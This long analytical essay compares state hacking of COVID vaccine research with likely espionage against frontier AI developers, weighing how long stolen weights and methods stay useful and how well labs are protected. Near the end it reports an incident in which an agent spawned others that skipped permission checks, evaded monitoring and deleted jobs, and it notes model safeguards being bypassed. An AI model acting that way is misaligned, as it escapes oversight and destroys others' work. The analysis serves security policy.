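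Afrigen had a laboratory version of an mRNA vaccine by the second week of January 2022, according to Manila Bulletin's *S. African biotech firm makes Africa's first mRNA vaccine* (2022). A university laboratory in Johannesburg had used public information to design the DNA template for the mRNA. Afrigen bought a Canadian machine for wrapping the mRNA in lipids, and the machine's maker also sold a ready-made lipid mixture. Afrigen's scientific director, Caryn Fenner, told Herder and Benavides that the machine was "not that difficult to use", although sceptics had expected the wrapping to be very difficult. About two years after Moderna began production, a small company could make something similar in the laboratory without stealing anything.

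Afrigen's chief executive, Petro Terblanche, said the company still lacked details it needed to make the vaccine the way Moderna did, including the proportions of the four lipids, the conditions for mixing them and some of the standard operating procedures (Cullinan, 2022, *Despite Moderna Withholding Tech Transfer, Afrigen Makes mRNA COVID Vaccine*). Terblanche said that without Moderna's help, Afrigen would have to experiment until it got them right.

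Many of the gaps concern the move from small batches to mass production. Corbett and colleagues had published an outline of how they purified mRNA for the mouse experiments. But according to *From lab to mass production* (Panagopoulos and Sideri, 2023), known purification methods either don't work on a large scale or remove only some impurities, so Moderna combines several techniques in ways it hasn't disclosed. Each batch also has to be tested, and some of the tests require reference samples that outsiders may not have.

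Panagopoulos and Sideri describe how much know-how a vaccine maker has to pass on, even for the simplest part of the process. When Pfizer hired Thermo Fisher to fill and cap vials, it handed over more than 500 secret files with at least 5,000 pages of documents, and the transfer still took a team of 24 people and seven months. This example doesn't show whether a state could use such files without the people who wrote them.

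Martin Friede, who coordinated the programme for the WHO, told Cullinan that the South Africans could have had their own vaccine approved in 12 to 18 months with technology and data from a company that already had an approved vaccine. Without that help, he said, it would take at least three years. The difference is at least a year and a half, far more time than a thief could have gained from the protocol or the trial results. That difference reflects more than manufacturing know-how, because Friede was also counting on clinical data that would have sped up approval.

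Even three years proved optimistic. By September 2023, Afrigen's vaccine had performed about as well as Moderna's in mice and hamsters, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the project to crack the wealthy world's lock on* (2023). The company had also worked out how to make enough for a human trial, but it had cancelled the trials planned for that summer because its vaccine was based on Moderna's original version, which worked less well against the newer variants. The vaccine did not pass its animal safety study until 2025, almost four years after the programme began, according to an April announcement by Medicines Patent Pool (2025), which runs the programme with the WHO.

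Secrecy explains only part of that delay. Afrigen also had to raise money and train other manufacturers, and it had less reason to hurry once newer vaccines were available. A state with a large drug industry could probably have closed the gaps sooner, especially if it didn't care about patents. But American government scientists began sharing their knowledge with Afrigen in 2022 and invited its staff for training, which is help a spy agency could not openly ask for. The South African case shows fairly well which knowledge was missing, but only roughly how long a determined state would have needed to replace it.

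### Which secrets lasted

| Item | First existed | Became public | Longest likely head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results in mice | By 16 March 2020 | 5 August 2020 | About 5 months |
| First human results | About 9 June 2020 | July 2020 | About 5 weeks |
| Final-stage trial protocol | 15 June 2020 | 17 September 2020 | 3 months |
| Efficacy result | Mid-November 2020 | Mid-November (headline), end of December (paper) | Days for the headline, 6 weeks for the details |
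| mRNA sequence | Mid-January 2020 | March 2021 | 14 months |
| A patent application | Date of filing | Up to 18 months later | 18 months |
| Large-scale manufacturing methods | During 2020 | Never in full | At least 18 months, with no fixed end |

Moderna published its results quickly because regulators wouldn't authorise a vaccine, and doctors wouldn't recommend it, without seeing evidence that it worked. Neither group needed the purification method to be public. Regulators had to examine how the company made the vaccine, but they could do so in confidence. Someone who broke into a regulator's files, as hackers did at the European Medicines Agency, could therefore have taken both trial data that was weeks from publication and manufacturing details that might never be published.

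The manufacturing methods also stayed useful for longer than the product. By 2023 the original vaccine was out of date, but Afrigen was still teaching other manufacturers how to make mRNA so they could develop vaccines against other diseases. An AI developer's methods may likewise stay useful for longer than any one model.

Only some vaccine research was about to become public anyway. Trial results were, so the argument that states have even more reason to steal AI secrets than vaccine research holds for them. It fails for manufacturing methods, because a state that wanted those was already seeking a lasting secret.

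Treating all vaccine secrets as short-lived exaggerates the difference between the two cases and may lead to predicting too much targeting of AI developers. Assuming that every hacker wanted manufacturing methods leads to a different mistake. Attempts to get trial results are a poor guide to what spies would look for at an AI company, because a trial result could help a government decide which doses to buy, and no AI secret has quite that use.

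The number of attempts of each kind is unknown, and the official warnings are too broad to determine it. Australia's cybersecurity agency, quoted by Winterford, said that states wanted information and intellectual property about vaccines, treatments and the wider response to the pandemic, a description that covers nearly everything in the table.

### What the dates reveal about motives

Publication dates can rule out some explanations. A Chinese hacker allegedly scouted a Massachusetts vaccine company on 27 January 2020, before anyone had received Moderna's vaccine. If the company was Moderna, it had a sequence and the first manufacturing records at the time, but no trial results. The timing still doesn't show what the hacker ultimately wanted, because a hacker who gets into a network in January can stay there and read the results in June.

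The dates are also known only in hindsight. In June 2020, a spy deciding what to steal didn't know that Moderna would release its protocol in September or that the vaccine would work. An intelligence service might have expected to gain two years and gained only three months. Its decision should be judged by what it expected at the time.

Even a short head start on the information could still have been useful to a government deciding which vaccine to order. It might also have wanted to read the raw data after publication, to check whether the company had left anything out.

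States risked condemnation to get vaccine research that would often be public within months. This shows that they valued the research very highly only if the attempts took substantial effort. A service whose hackers were already targeting other companies may have needed only a few days to add one more. An officer could have approved that for a five-week head start, or without asking when the results were due.

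## How long an AI lead lasts

The argument that states have more reason to steal from AI developers than from vaccine makers relies on a lead in AI being a lasting strategic asset. How long a stolen lead lasts depends on what was taken. A stolen model can be out of date within months, and the ability to train the next one, which can last for years, is mostly impossible to copy.

### What a thief could take

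Stolen weights are useful immediately, without further research, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report. But the weights reveal only some of the methods behind the model. Their useful life ends when a model that anyone can use becomes as good, because the thief could then have got an equivalent without stealing it.

Algorithmic secrets, which the RAND researchers call "insights", can stay useful after several models have been replaced. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. Someone who stole this method before publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

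A secret method stops giving an advantage when a better one replaces it or someone else discovers it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some secrets give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, but they don't measure how long any particular secret lasted. They cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, stolen methods that halved the computing power a state needed for training would put it about eight months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

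A state may be able to steal a method without hacking. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The state would still need computing power, data and engineers to apply the method. Without them, it could only sell the method or use it for a smaller project.

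Those chips, data and staff let a company keep producing better models, and they come closest to being a lasting asset. A hacker can copy training data, and a state can hire away engineers, but nobody can acquire a data centre by hacking. *Our latest work*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, includes a November 2026 estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Stealing a model would do little to close that gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million on computing for the final training of one model, but analysts cited in the RAND report put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

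This capacity loses value too, unless its owner keeps buying more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Models also produce findings that are worth stealing in their own right, such as a flaw in widely used software. A finding may fit on a few pages, and a thief may be able to use it without special hardware. A software flaw keeps its value until users install the fix, but others may discover the flaw before then. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe how an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, worked out flaws in Firefox from fixes that the browser's maker had published but not yet shipped, and could build a working attack for about $1,000 of computing. A thief who already knew of such a flaw would therefore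 have lost exclusive use of it on the day the fix appeared online, before most users were protected.

### The gap between open and closed models

The most obvious substitute for stolen weights is an open-weight model. How long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, is therefore a rough estimate of how long stolen weights stay useful. Epoch AI measures this gap with an index that combines many tests of ability, and found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in October 2025 at about three months.

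Other measurements give longer gaps. In May, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months before it. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can fit a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests may be the better guide. If so, stolen weights would stay useful for longer than Epoch AI's average suggests.

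Spy agencies may care most about hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it with 70 short tasks and with simulated networks that a model had to break into step by step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models that performed similarly. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used different tests and placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. These results don't show a clear trend, but nearly all fall between three and ten months.

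Some of Moderna's research, such as its trial protocol, stayed private for about as long. A single model's weights are fairly similar to vaccine research in this respect, so the claim that AI secrets last much longer is wrong for those weights.

One reason not to rely too heavily on the comparison is that the gap would widen if the mostly Chinese companies that release strong open-weight models stopped releasing them. A crackdown on copying could also make stolen weights useful for longer, if the American accusations of distillation are right and some of these companies keep up partly by copying closed models.

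Each model is soon outdated, so a state that steals one in January and wants to stay level with the best will need another by the summer. The vaccine record could therefore be a good guide to how hard a state will try to steal any one model and still lead to forecasts of far too few attempts over five years.

### What falling costs do to a stolen model

The price of using AI is also falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

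If a stolen model does a job for $100, then a year later, with prices falling at the average rate, someone with no stolen material could get the same performance for about $8. A thief who kept running the old model would miss much of that saving, because in the OpenAI example it came from switching to a new model. Prices also fall fastest when a level of ability is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that they drop 66 per cent in the first quarter, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors arrive. The cost advantage of stolen weights would therefore shrink most in the first few months after the theft.

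The 13-fold figure is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which prices fell more than 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about threefold on another. Prices also include the seller's profit, which a thief running a model on its own chips doesn't pay.

The cost of running a model matters to a state that wants to sort through millions of intercepted messages, but not to one that wants to break into a single foreign ministry. In AISI's tests, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with a closed Anthropic model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. No intelligence service would choose between them on price. For an operation like that, falling costs are a poor guide to the value of stolen weights, and the gap in ability is a much better one.

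### Why some states could simply download a model

In 2020 no government had an older COVID-19 vaccine to use while it waited for the best one. But if Russia, Iran or North Korea is content with an AI model some months behind the best, it can download one legally and at no risk.

A downloaded open-weight model has most of the practical advantages of stolen weights. AISI points out that users can run it on private computers, where its developer cannot monitor them, and that the developer cannot withdraw it later. Users can also remove its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past that model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. A state also does not need a large data centre for modest uses. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small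 enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, applies the same reasoning to stolen weights a state might want to sell. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, buyers have little reason to pay for a slightly better model. Banerjee also doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by offering public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price.

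The vaccine record therefore predicts too much theft of weights by these states, though this is less true of China. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, so China already has whatever those models offer. It is competing with the American developers and would hope to make up the months by which it trails them by stealing their weights.

### What a download cannot replace

An older model is no use to a state that wants something only the newest one can do. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when Z.ai released it, but CAISI rated it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a Chinese model released a month after GLM-5.2.

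The strongest models may also be unreleased. The measured gaps start from the day a developer releases a closed model, but an intruder might copy it while the company is still testing it. If testing takes three months and open-weight models catch up four months after release, a copy stolen at the start of testing stays ahead of them for seven months. Banerjee thinks theft makes the most sense when the model is unreleased, especially if it speeds up AI research. A thief could then use the model to build its successors, and could keep benefiting after the stolen weights were out of date.

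Developers also hold back abilities they consider dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues concluded that models with similar abilities had arrived. By that account, Anthropic kept the ability out of general circulation for about four months. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about a free competitor, and Barry's tests suggest that GLM-5.3 is still some way behind. If its lag of six to seven months is counted back from its release date, it reaches January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Building one kind of attack unaided may be easier than matching a model across a whole set of tests.

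A spy might also steal a model to learn its weaknesses. If a rival's armed forces or ministries rely on a particular model, someone with the weights can search in private for inputs that make it leak information or give bad advice. Even a more capable model would be a poor substitute for this purpose. How long the weights stay useful would then depend on how long the rival keeps using the model, which in a government could be years after better ones exist.

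States therefore still have a reason to steal from AI developers, but it differs from the reason in the vaccine cases. A state that has already downloaded a good model would probably ignore most of what a developer owns and look for the few things it cannot get elsewhere.

### A worked example

The value of a theft to a state is roughly its monthly benefit times the number of months that what was stolen stays useful, minus the cost of the theft. The benefit should include only what the state couldn't get otherwise, such as by downloading a model. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, and are only meant to show how the parts of this calculation affect one another.

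| Theft (invented numbers) | Monthly benefit | Useful life in months | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine research in a pandemic | 100 | 3 | 20 | 280 |
| One model's weights | 20 | 4 | 20 | 60 |
| Weights of five models in a row | 20 | 4 each | 20 each | 300 |
| An algorithmic secret, for a state with enough chips | 15 | 24 | 40 | 320 |
| One model's weights, for a state nearly satisfied with a download | 4 | 4 | 20 | −4 |

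The vaccine research is worth more than four times as much as one set of weights, even though it goes out of date sooner. Weights that last four months would have to bring in 75 units a month to be worth as much at the same cost. The "more reason to steal" defence therefore fails for a single model unless the model is almost as urgent as a vaccine.

Stealing the algorithmic secret produces a net gain, because two years of use make up for the low monthly benefit. But a state that lacks the chips to use the secret and cannot sell it gets no monthly benefit and loses 40 units on the theft.

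A series of thefts can also overtake the vaccine research, but in this example only at the fifth model. If a new model worth stealing appears every four months, the fifth theft comes 16 months after the first. Repetition helps only when each theft is worthwhile on its own. The state that is nearly satisfied with a download loses 4 units every time, so it has no reason to begin.

The cost of each theft may not stay the same either. Hackers who keep their access to a company's network might spend 20 units stealing the first model and only 5 on each later one, and the series would then overtake the vaccine research with the fourth model. Banerjee raises the opposite possibility, that a developer would tighten its security after a theft and the thieves might get only one chance. If the cost doubled each time, the third theft would break even and the thieves would have no reason to attempt a fourth.

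So far the example assumes that every attempt succeeds. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, the vaccine theft is worth trying when the chance of success is above about 7 per cent, because it costs 20 units and yields 300 if it succeeds. Stealing one set of weights costs the same but yields only 80 units, so the chance has to be above 25 per cent. If the benefits of stealing a model are as modest as in this example, the same level of security would deter more attempts on an AI developer than on a vaccine company, and a forecast based on the vaccine record would overestimate the number of attempts on well-protected weights.

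### The withheld cryptographic findings

Anthropic and OpenAI now hold a secret that resembles vaccine research much more closely than model weights do. On 5 December 2026 they announced that researchers at each company, working separately with unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and will not publish their methods. They say the public faces no immediate threat.

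The methods will lose value as organisations switch to newer standards, which rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems by mid-2027, and the critical ones sooner, so a spy could use the methods against either company for about seven months at most. Organisations that switch later would be exposed for longer. If the methods allow someone to decrypt messages, a state could still read any that it recorded before the switch.

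Almost every government has a use for this knowledge, which could help it read other countries' messages and would show it which of its own systems to replace first. Like early vaccine results, the findings could therefore interest even a government with no industry of its own in the field. North Korea would gain little from a slightly better model, but it might gain a great deal if the findings include a weakness in the cryptography that banks or cryptocurrency companies use.

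Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has said publicly that the discovery is new and valid, which gives outsiders the equivalent of a vaccine trial's headline result. A rival laboratory can therefore search for the discovery with some confidence that it exists. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could too, and the companies warned in a joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs." If a Chinese company made the same discovery in the spring, China would no longer need to steal it.

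Anthropic and OpenAI can help make their secret less useful to a thief, because every organisation they persuade to switch is one fewer target for the stolen methods. Moderna could do nothing to stop a government from benefiting from stolen trial results. On 2 December, three days before the companies' announcement, the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to switch immediately. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call.

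The vaccine record may be a good guide to which states will try to steal findings like these and for how long. It suggests that many states would try within a few months of one another and that some would lose interest as the old cryptography went out of use. They may also target the few researchers who had tested the model's cryptographic work, much as Xu Zewei allegedly targeted the email of virologists. Copying those researchers' mailboxes could give a state the findings without the model's weights.

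## How many targets there are and how well they are protected

A state that wants to steal the best AI research has only a few companies to target, whereas one that wanted vaccine research in 2020 could choose among more than two hundred projects. The number of targets affects how widely a spy has to search and how many attacks each organisation has to withstand. Whether those attacks work depends more on how well the organisations protect themselves, which is much harder to measure.

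### Hundreds of vaccines and a few AI companies

As of 12 November 2020, the World Health Organization listed 48 COVID-19 vaccine candidates in human trials and 164 at earlier stages. The total of 212 is not a count of developers, because some organisations had several candidates and others shared one, as Pfizer and BioNTech did.

No equivalent official list exists for frontier AI, and any count depends on how close to the frontier a company has to be. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have the strongest public models. Meta, SpaceX's AI division and the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, bring the total to about ten. About twenty companies have signed the safety commitments that governments announced at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but several of them have never trained a leading model. Even if all twenty are counted, there were ten times as many vaccine candidates as there are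 AI developers.

China has little need to hack companies in its own country, so Chinese spies may have as few as three to five worthwhile targets.

### What a spy could know in advance

In early 2020 nobody knew which vaccine would work, so spies had good reason to collect from many developers. Suppose three of the 48 vaccines in human trials would prove worth copying, and a spy could break into five developers picked at random. The spy would have about a 29 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the three, and would need ten break-ins to raise that chance to just over half. By contrast, five successful break-ins at AI companies could cover every leading American developer.

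Spies would not have picked their targets at random. By November, about ten vaccines had reached final-stage trials, and their developers had announced it, so spies could tell which candidates were furthest along. But the earliest probes came in January, before any human trial had started, and information about even a failed candidate could help a rival avoid the same failure.

It is easier to find out who leads in AI, because public tests rank new models soon after their release. But the rankings leave out models that outsiders can't test. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one that it called Model 2 and had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In an internal test of diagnosing research problems that Anthropic had already solved, Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 per cent of them, compared with 50.3 per cent for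 Claude Mythos 5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A spy relying on public rankings might have identified the right company but missed its stronger model.

Outsiders find it even harder to tell who has the best algorithmic secrets. Public tests rank finished models, and a company in fourth place may have a better method for one stage of training than the leader. A state that wants methods may therefore search almost as widely as the vaccine spies did, including at start-ups and universities. For weights, however, a forecast based on the vaccine record would include too many targets.

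### More attacks on each company

If there are fewer targets, each may be attacked more often. If states made 2,000 attempts (an invented number) on 212 vaccine projects, the average project would face nine or ten. The same number of attempts on five AI developers would average 400 each. A forecaster who expects a long list of victims, as in 2020, could correctly predict the total amount of hacking but badly underestimate how much one company will face.

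Governments can also do more for each company when there are five than when there are two hundred. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, thinks AI developers would benefit from the US government's classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Officials could hardly have given that kind of help to every university with a vaccine candidate.

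But an obvious target also needs more protection. Ladish (2024) points out in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that a company can manage with weaker security if it is number 400 on a state's list of priorities. Most of the 212 vaccine projects were probably far down every state's list. A leading AI developer can't count on being a low priority, so it needs better security than the average vaccine project had to be equally safe.

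### Ways in through other companies

A thief could start with organisations other than the developers, so counting only developers understates the number of targets. In December 2020, Fortune reported that IBM researchers had found a phishing campaign against organisations linked to the refrigerated transport of vaccines. The sender posed as an executive of a Chinese company that makes medical refrigeration equipment. The emails went to the European Commission's tax and customs department, makers of solar panels for portable vaccine refrigerators, and petrochemical companies, which were probably targeted because they produce dry ice. None of these organisations was developing a vaccine. IBM saw possible signs of a state's involvement but couldn't say who was responsible or whether the campaign had worked.

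AI developers also depend on outsiders. They rent computers from cloud providers, buy software from other companies and pay contractors to rate their models' answers. In 2026 a few such contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of the models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations. The access had been open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and stopped it within 90 minutes.

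*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's document, says that the contractors did not get any weights. It also says that roughly 50,000 people did this kind of work on Anthropic's models over eleven months, and that only the contractors' employers had vetted them. A spy would not need to fool Anthropic's recruiters to become a contractor.

Cloud providers are a more serious concern, because they must hold a copy of the weights while running the model. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as it adds computing capacity at providers whose security varies. One provider may also host models from several developers, so a single break-in could expose them all.

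The vaccine record is a fairly good guide here because it leads forecasters to expect attacks on little-known suppliers as well as famous companies. Older cases suggest the same. Ladish says Chinese spies got plans for the F-35 fighter by starting with the less secure of the many companies that worked on it.

### Security at drug companies and universities

In June 2017, three years before the pandemic, one of the most expensive cyberattacks in history hit Merck, an American drug company that makes vaccines. The NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian supplier of accounting software to companies around the world and infected more than 40,000 computers at Merck. Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers and had to borrow doses of its own HPV vaccine from a US government stockpile. The American and British governments later blamed Russia's armed forces for the attack.

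The NotPetya malware that badly damaged Merck's computer systems in 2017 was probably aimed at Ukraine. If malware meant for another country could do that, a spy trying to get into Merck might have succeeded too. However, NotPetya destroyed data rather than stealing it. It also gave drug companies a strong reason to improve their defences before 2020, so it is poor evidence of how secure they were when hackers targeted vaccine research.

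Marene Allison, Johnson & Johnson's security chief, said in December 2020 that the major companies developing vaccines had strong defences, but that some of the third parties involved might not.

Security chiefs have little to gain from admitting weakness in public. Microsoft reported that most of the attacks it detected had failed, which gives Allison's view some support. But Microsoft could count only the attacks it detected, and it did not disclose how many of them had succeeded or how serious those were.

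Universities, where much vaccine research began, seem to have been easier to break into. Jisc, which runs the network that British universities share, had its own testers try to break into more than 50 of them. In a 2019 report published with the Higher Education Policy Institute, Jisc said the testers reached valuable data within two hours every time. In June 2020, the University of California, San Francisco paid criminals about $1.14 million to recover data they had encrypted at its medical school.

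A spy who couldn't get into a drug company might have found an early version of the same research at a university. AstraZeneca's vaccine, for example, came from Oxford. An average security level for "vaccine makers" would hide differences between partners, and the weakest partner's security may matter more to a thief than the average.

### RAND's five security levels

AI developers' security can at least be described on a common scale. RAND (2024) set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, so that companies and governments could discuss what a developer's precautions achieve. Each level corresponds to a more capable attacker than the one before. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 people then working at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. Ladish explains the levels roughly as follows.

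| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Individuals making random attacks |
| SL2 | Most opportunists, such as ransomware gangs and senders of mass phishing emails |
| SL3 | Fairly well-resourced groups with no state behind them |
| SL4 | States making a moderate effort, including strong ones with higher priorities elsewhere |
| SL5 | The most capable states when they badly want the weights |

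A company at SL3 would therefore probably fail to stop a serious attempt by a leading state. The rating does not indicate whether a state has made such an attempt.

The scale covers only the theft of model weights. RAND chose to focus on weights partly because they are easier to protect than other secrets. Weights take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice, and most employees can use a model without access to its weights. A model's design takes up far less space, and more people need to know it. A developer's level on the scale therefore probably overstates how well it protects its algorithmic secrets.

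### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Rosen, who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

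Anthropic disputed this account of the reviews and said that RAND had done them without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because an outside reviewer could miss a strong internal safeguard or assume that an ineffective one works.

But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* leads to much the same conclusion. Anthropic protects its models under its own standard, ASL-3, which is separate from RAND's scale. In May 2025 the company said that one aim of the standard was to prevent the theft of model weights. According to the report, ASL-3 is meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that use new combinations of unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can reliably stop these attackers.

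RAND's lack of access might therefore leave it unclear whether Anthropic is at level 3 or slightly below it, but it is hardly a reason to think the company has reached level 5. There is less evidence about OpenAI, which seems to have made no similar public admission, so its low rating depends more on Rosen and the newspaper's unnamed sources.

Progress may have been slow. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most AI companies were between levels 2 and 3, though that guess is not strictly comparable with the later reviews. The companies' security teams have certainly grown. Anthropic's went from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by the time of Ladish's talk. The companies may have improved a great deal without reaching the next level, because stopping states is so much harder than stopping criminals.

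### What the companies are doing

Anthropic's risk report lists ten safeguards for its model weights, including two-person approval for access, hardware security keys, restrictions on which programs may run, and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The public version blacks out caveats about six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't judge how well the safeguards work in practice.

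Limiting outgoing data helps protect model weights because they are so large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the company lets only one megabyte a second leave the machines that hold it, copying the whole model would take about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. The same limit would do little to protect vaccine secrets or AI training methods. If the 5,000 pages of manufacturing documents that Pfizer gave to Thermo Fisher came to 500 megabytes, a thief could copy them in less than nine minutes. An email about a new training method would take a fraction of a second.

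The companies are also guarding against spies among their own staff and visitors. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divided its offices with turnstiles and enclosed areas. Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence agencies to monitor its employees in "internal risk" roles. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where the company's most advanced AI team works.

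AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, complicate this work because they can also have access to sensitive systems, a problem with no equivalent for vaccine makers in 2020. In one incident in Anthropic's August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. That agent started others that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Neither the company's logs nor its automated monitoring covered these agents, and staff found out only because of the deletions. If an agent had copied something instead, staff might not have noticed.

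Stopping the most capable states would require much more. Rosen says developers would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow their research. Ladish guessed in 2024 that level 5 might use about a third of an AI company's budget, and cited RAND's suggestion that the research needed to reach it could take five years. A company that spent this much while its competitors didn't would risk falling behind.

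Anthropic says it plans "moonshot R&D for security", ambitious projects to protect itself against the best-resourced attackers. It intends to complete significant ones by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research. Mowshowitz noted in August that the company was still protecting its model weights at ASL-3.

### A break-in by security researchers

In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian company, had used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI. They did so as part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026).

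The break-in does not show that a thief could have copied a model. RAND's scale covers only the theft of weights, and a company may protect its other systems less well, so the researchers could have broken into a company that rates level 3.

Break-ins of this kind are more worrying for algorithmic secrets. AI researchers discuss their work in internal messages, which may be enough for a state to learn that a method exists and roughly how it works. In 2020, Xu Zewei was allegedly told to get into virologists' mailboxes, not their laboratories' most secure machines. If three outsiders can break into a leading developer, a state that wants algorithmic secrets may never need to get past the defences around the weights.

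### Whether AI developers have better protection than vaccine makers did

Nobody has measured the security of vaccine makers and AI developers in the same way. RAND published its security scale in 2024, after the vaccine race, and designed it for model weights, which have no close equivalent at a drug company. Allison's description of strong defences can't be converted into a level on that scale.

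Break-in tests are the closest thing to a common measure of protection. Jisc's testers needed less than two hours to reach valuable data at British universities, and Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI. But Jisc's testers were looking for valuable university data in general, and Hacktron's researchers tested a single company with an AI tool that did not exist in 2019. Neither result gives an estimate of how well Moderna was protected in 2020 or how well the computers that hold Claude's weights are protected.

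Counting known breaches would be more misleading, because companies that watch their networks closely find more intrusions. Ladish says that most of the targets in leaked US National Security Agency records never appeared in public disclosures.

Attackers have also improved since 2020. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes how AI lets them attack more systems, faster and with fewer resources. An AI developer today could therefore have better defences than any vaccine maker had and still be easier to steal from.

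The evidence is consistent with the view that large drug companies in 2020 and leading AI developers in 2026 could both stop most criminals but not a determined major state. It is too thin to show which group could resist such a state longer. Forecasters would therefore have no good reason to adjust the vaccine hackers' success rate up or down for AI, even if they knew it.

### What protection predicts

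States still try to breach well-protected targets. US officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching several government agencies' networks, including sensitive ones that the CIA and FBI use, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). These agencies surely take more precautions than most companies, but their secrets are valuable enough that states try anyway.

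Ladish argues that the most capable states can get into almost any target, but that protection makes doing so expensive. Using a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about risks revealing it, and replacing it can cost millions of dollars. A state will therefore try a cheaper method first and save its best tools for targets that justify their use.

If a secret is hard enough to steal, some states will give up on it. This is most likely for model weights, whose value may last only a few months, and for states that are nearly satisfied with a model they can download. Better security could therefore reduce the number of serious attempts to copy weights, even though states would want better AI as much as before.

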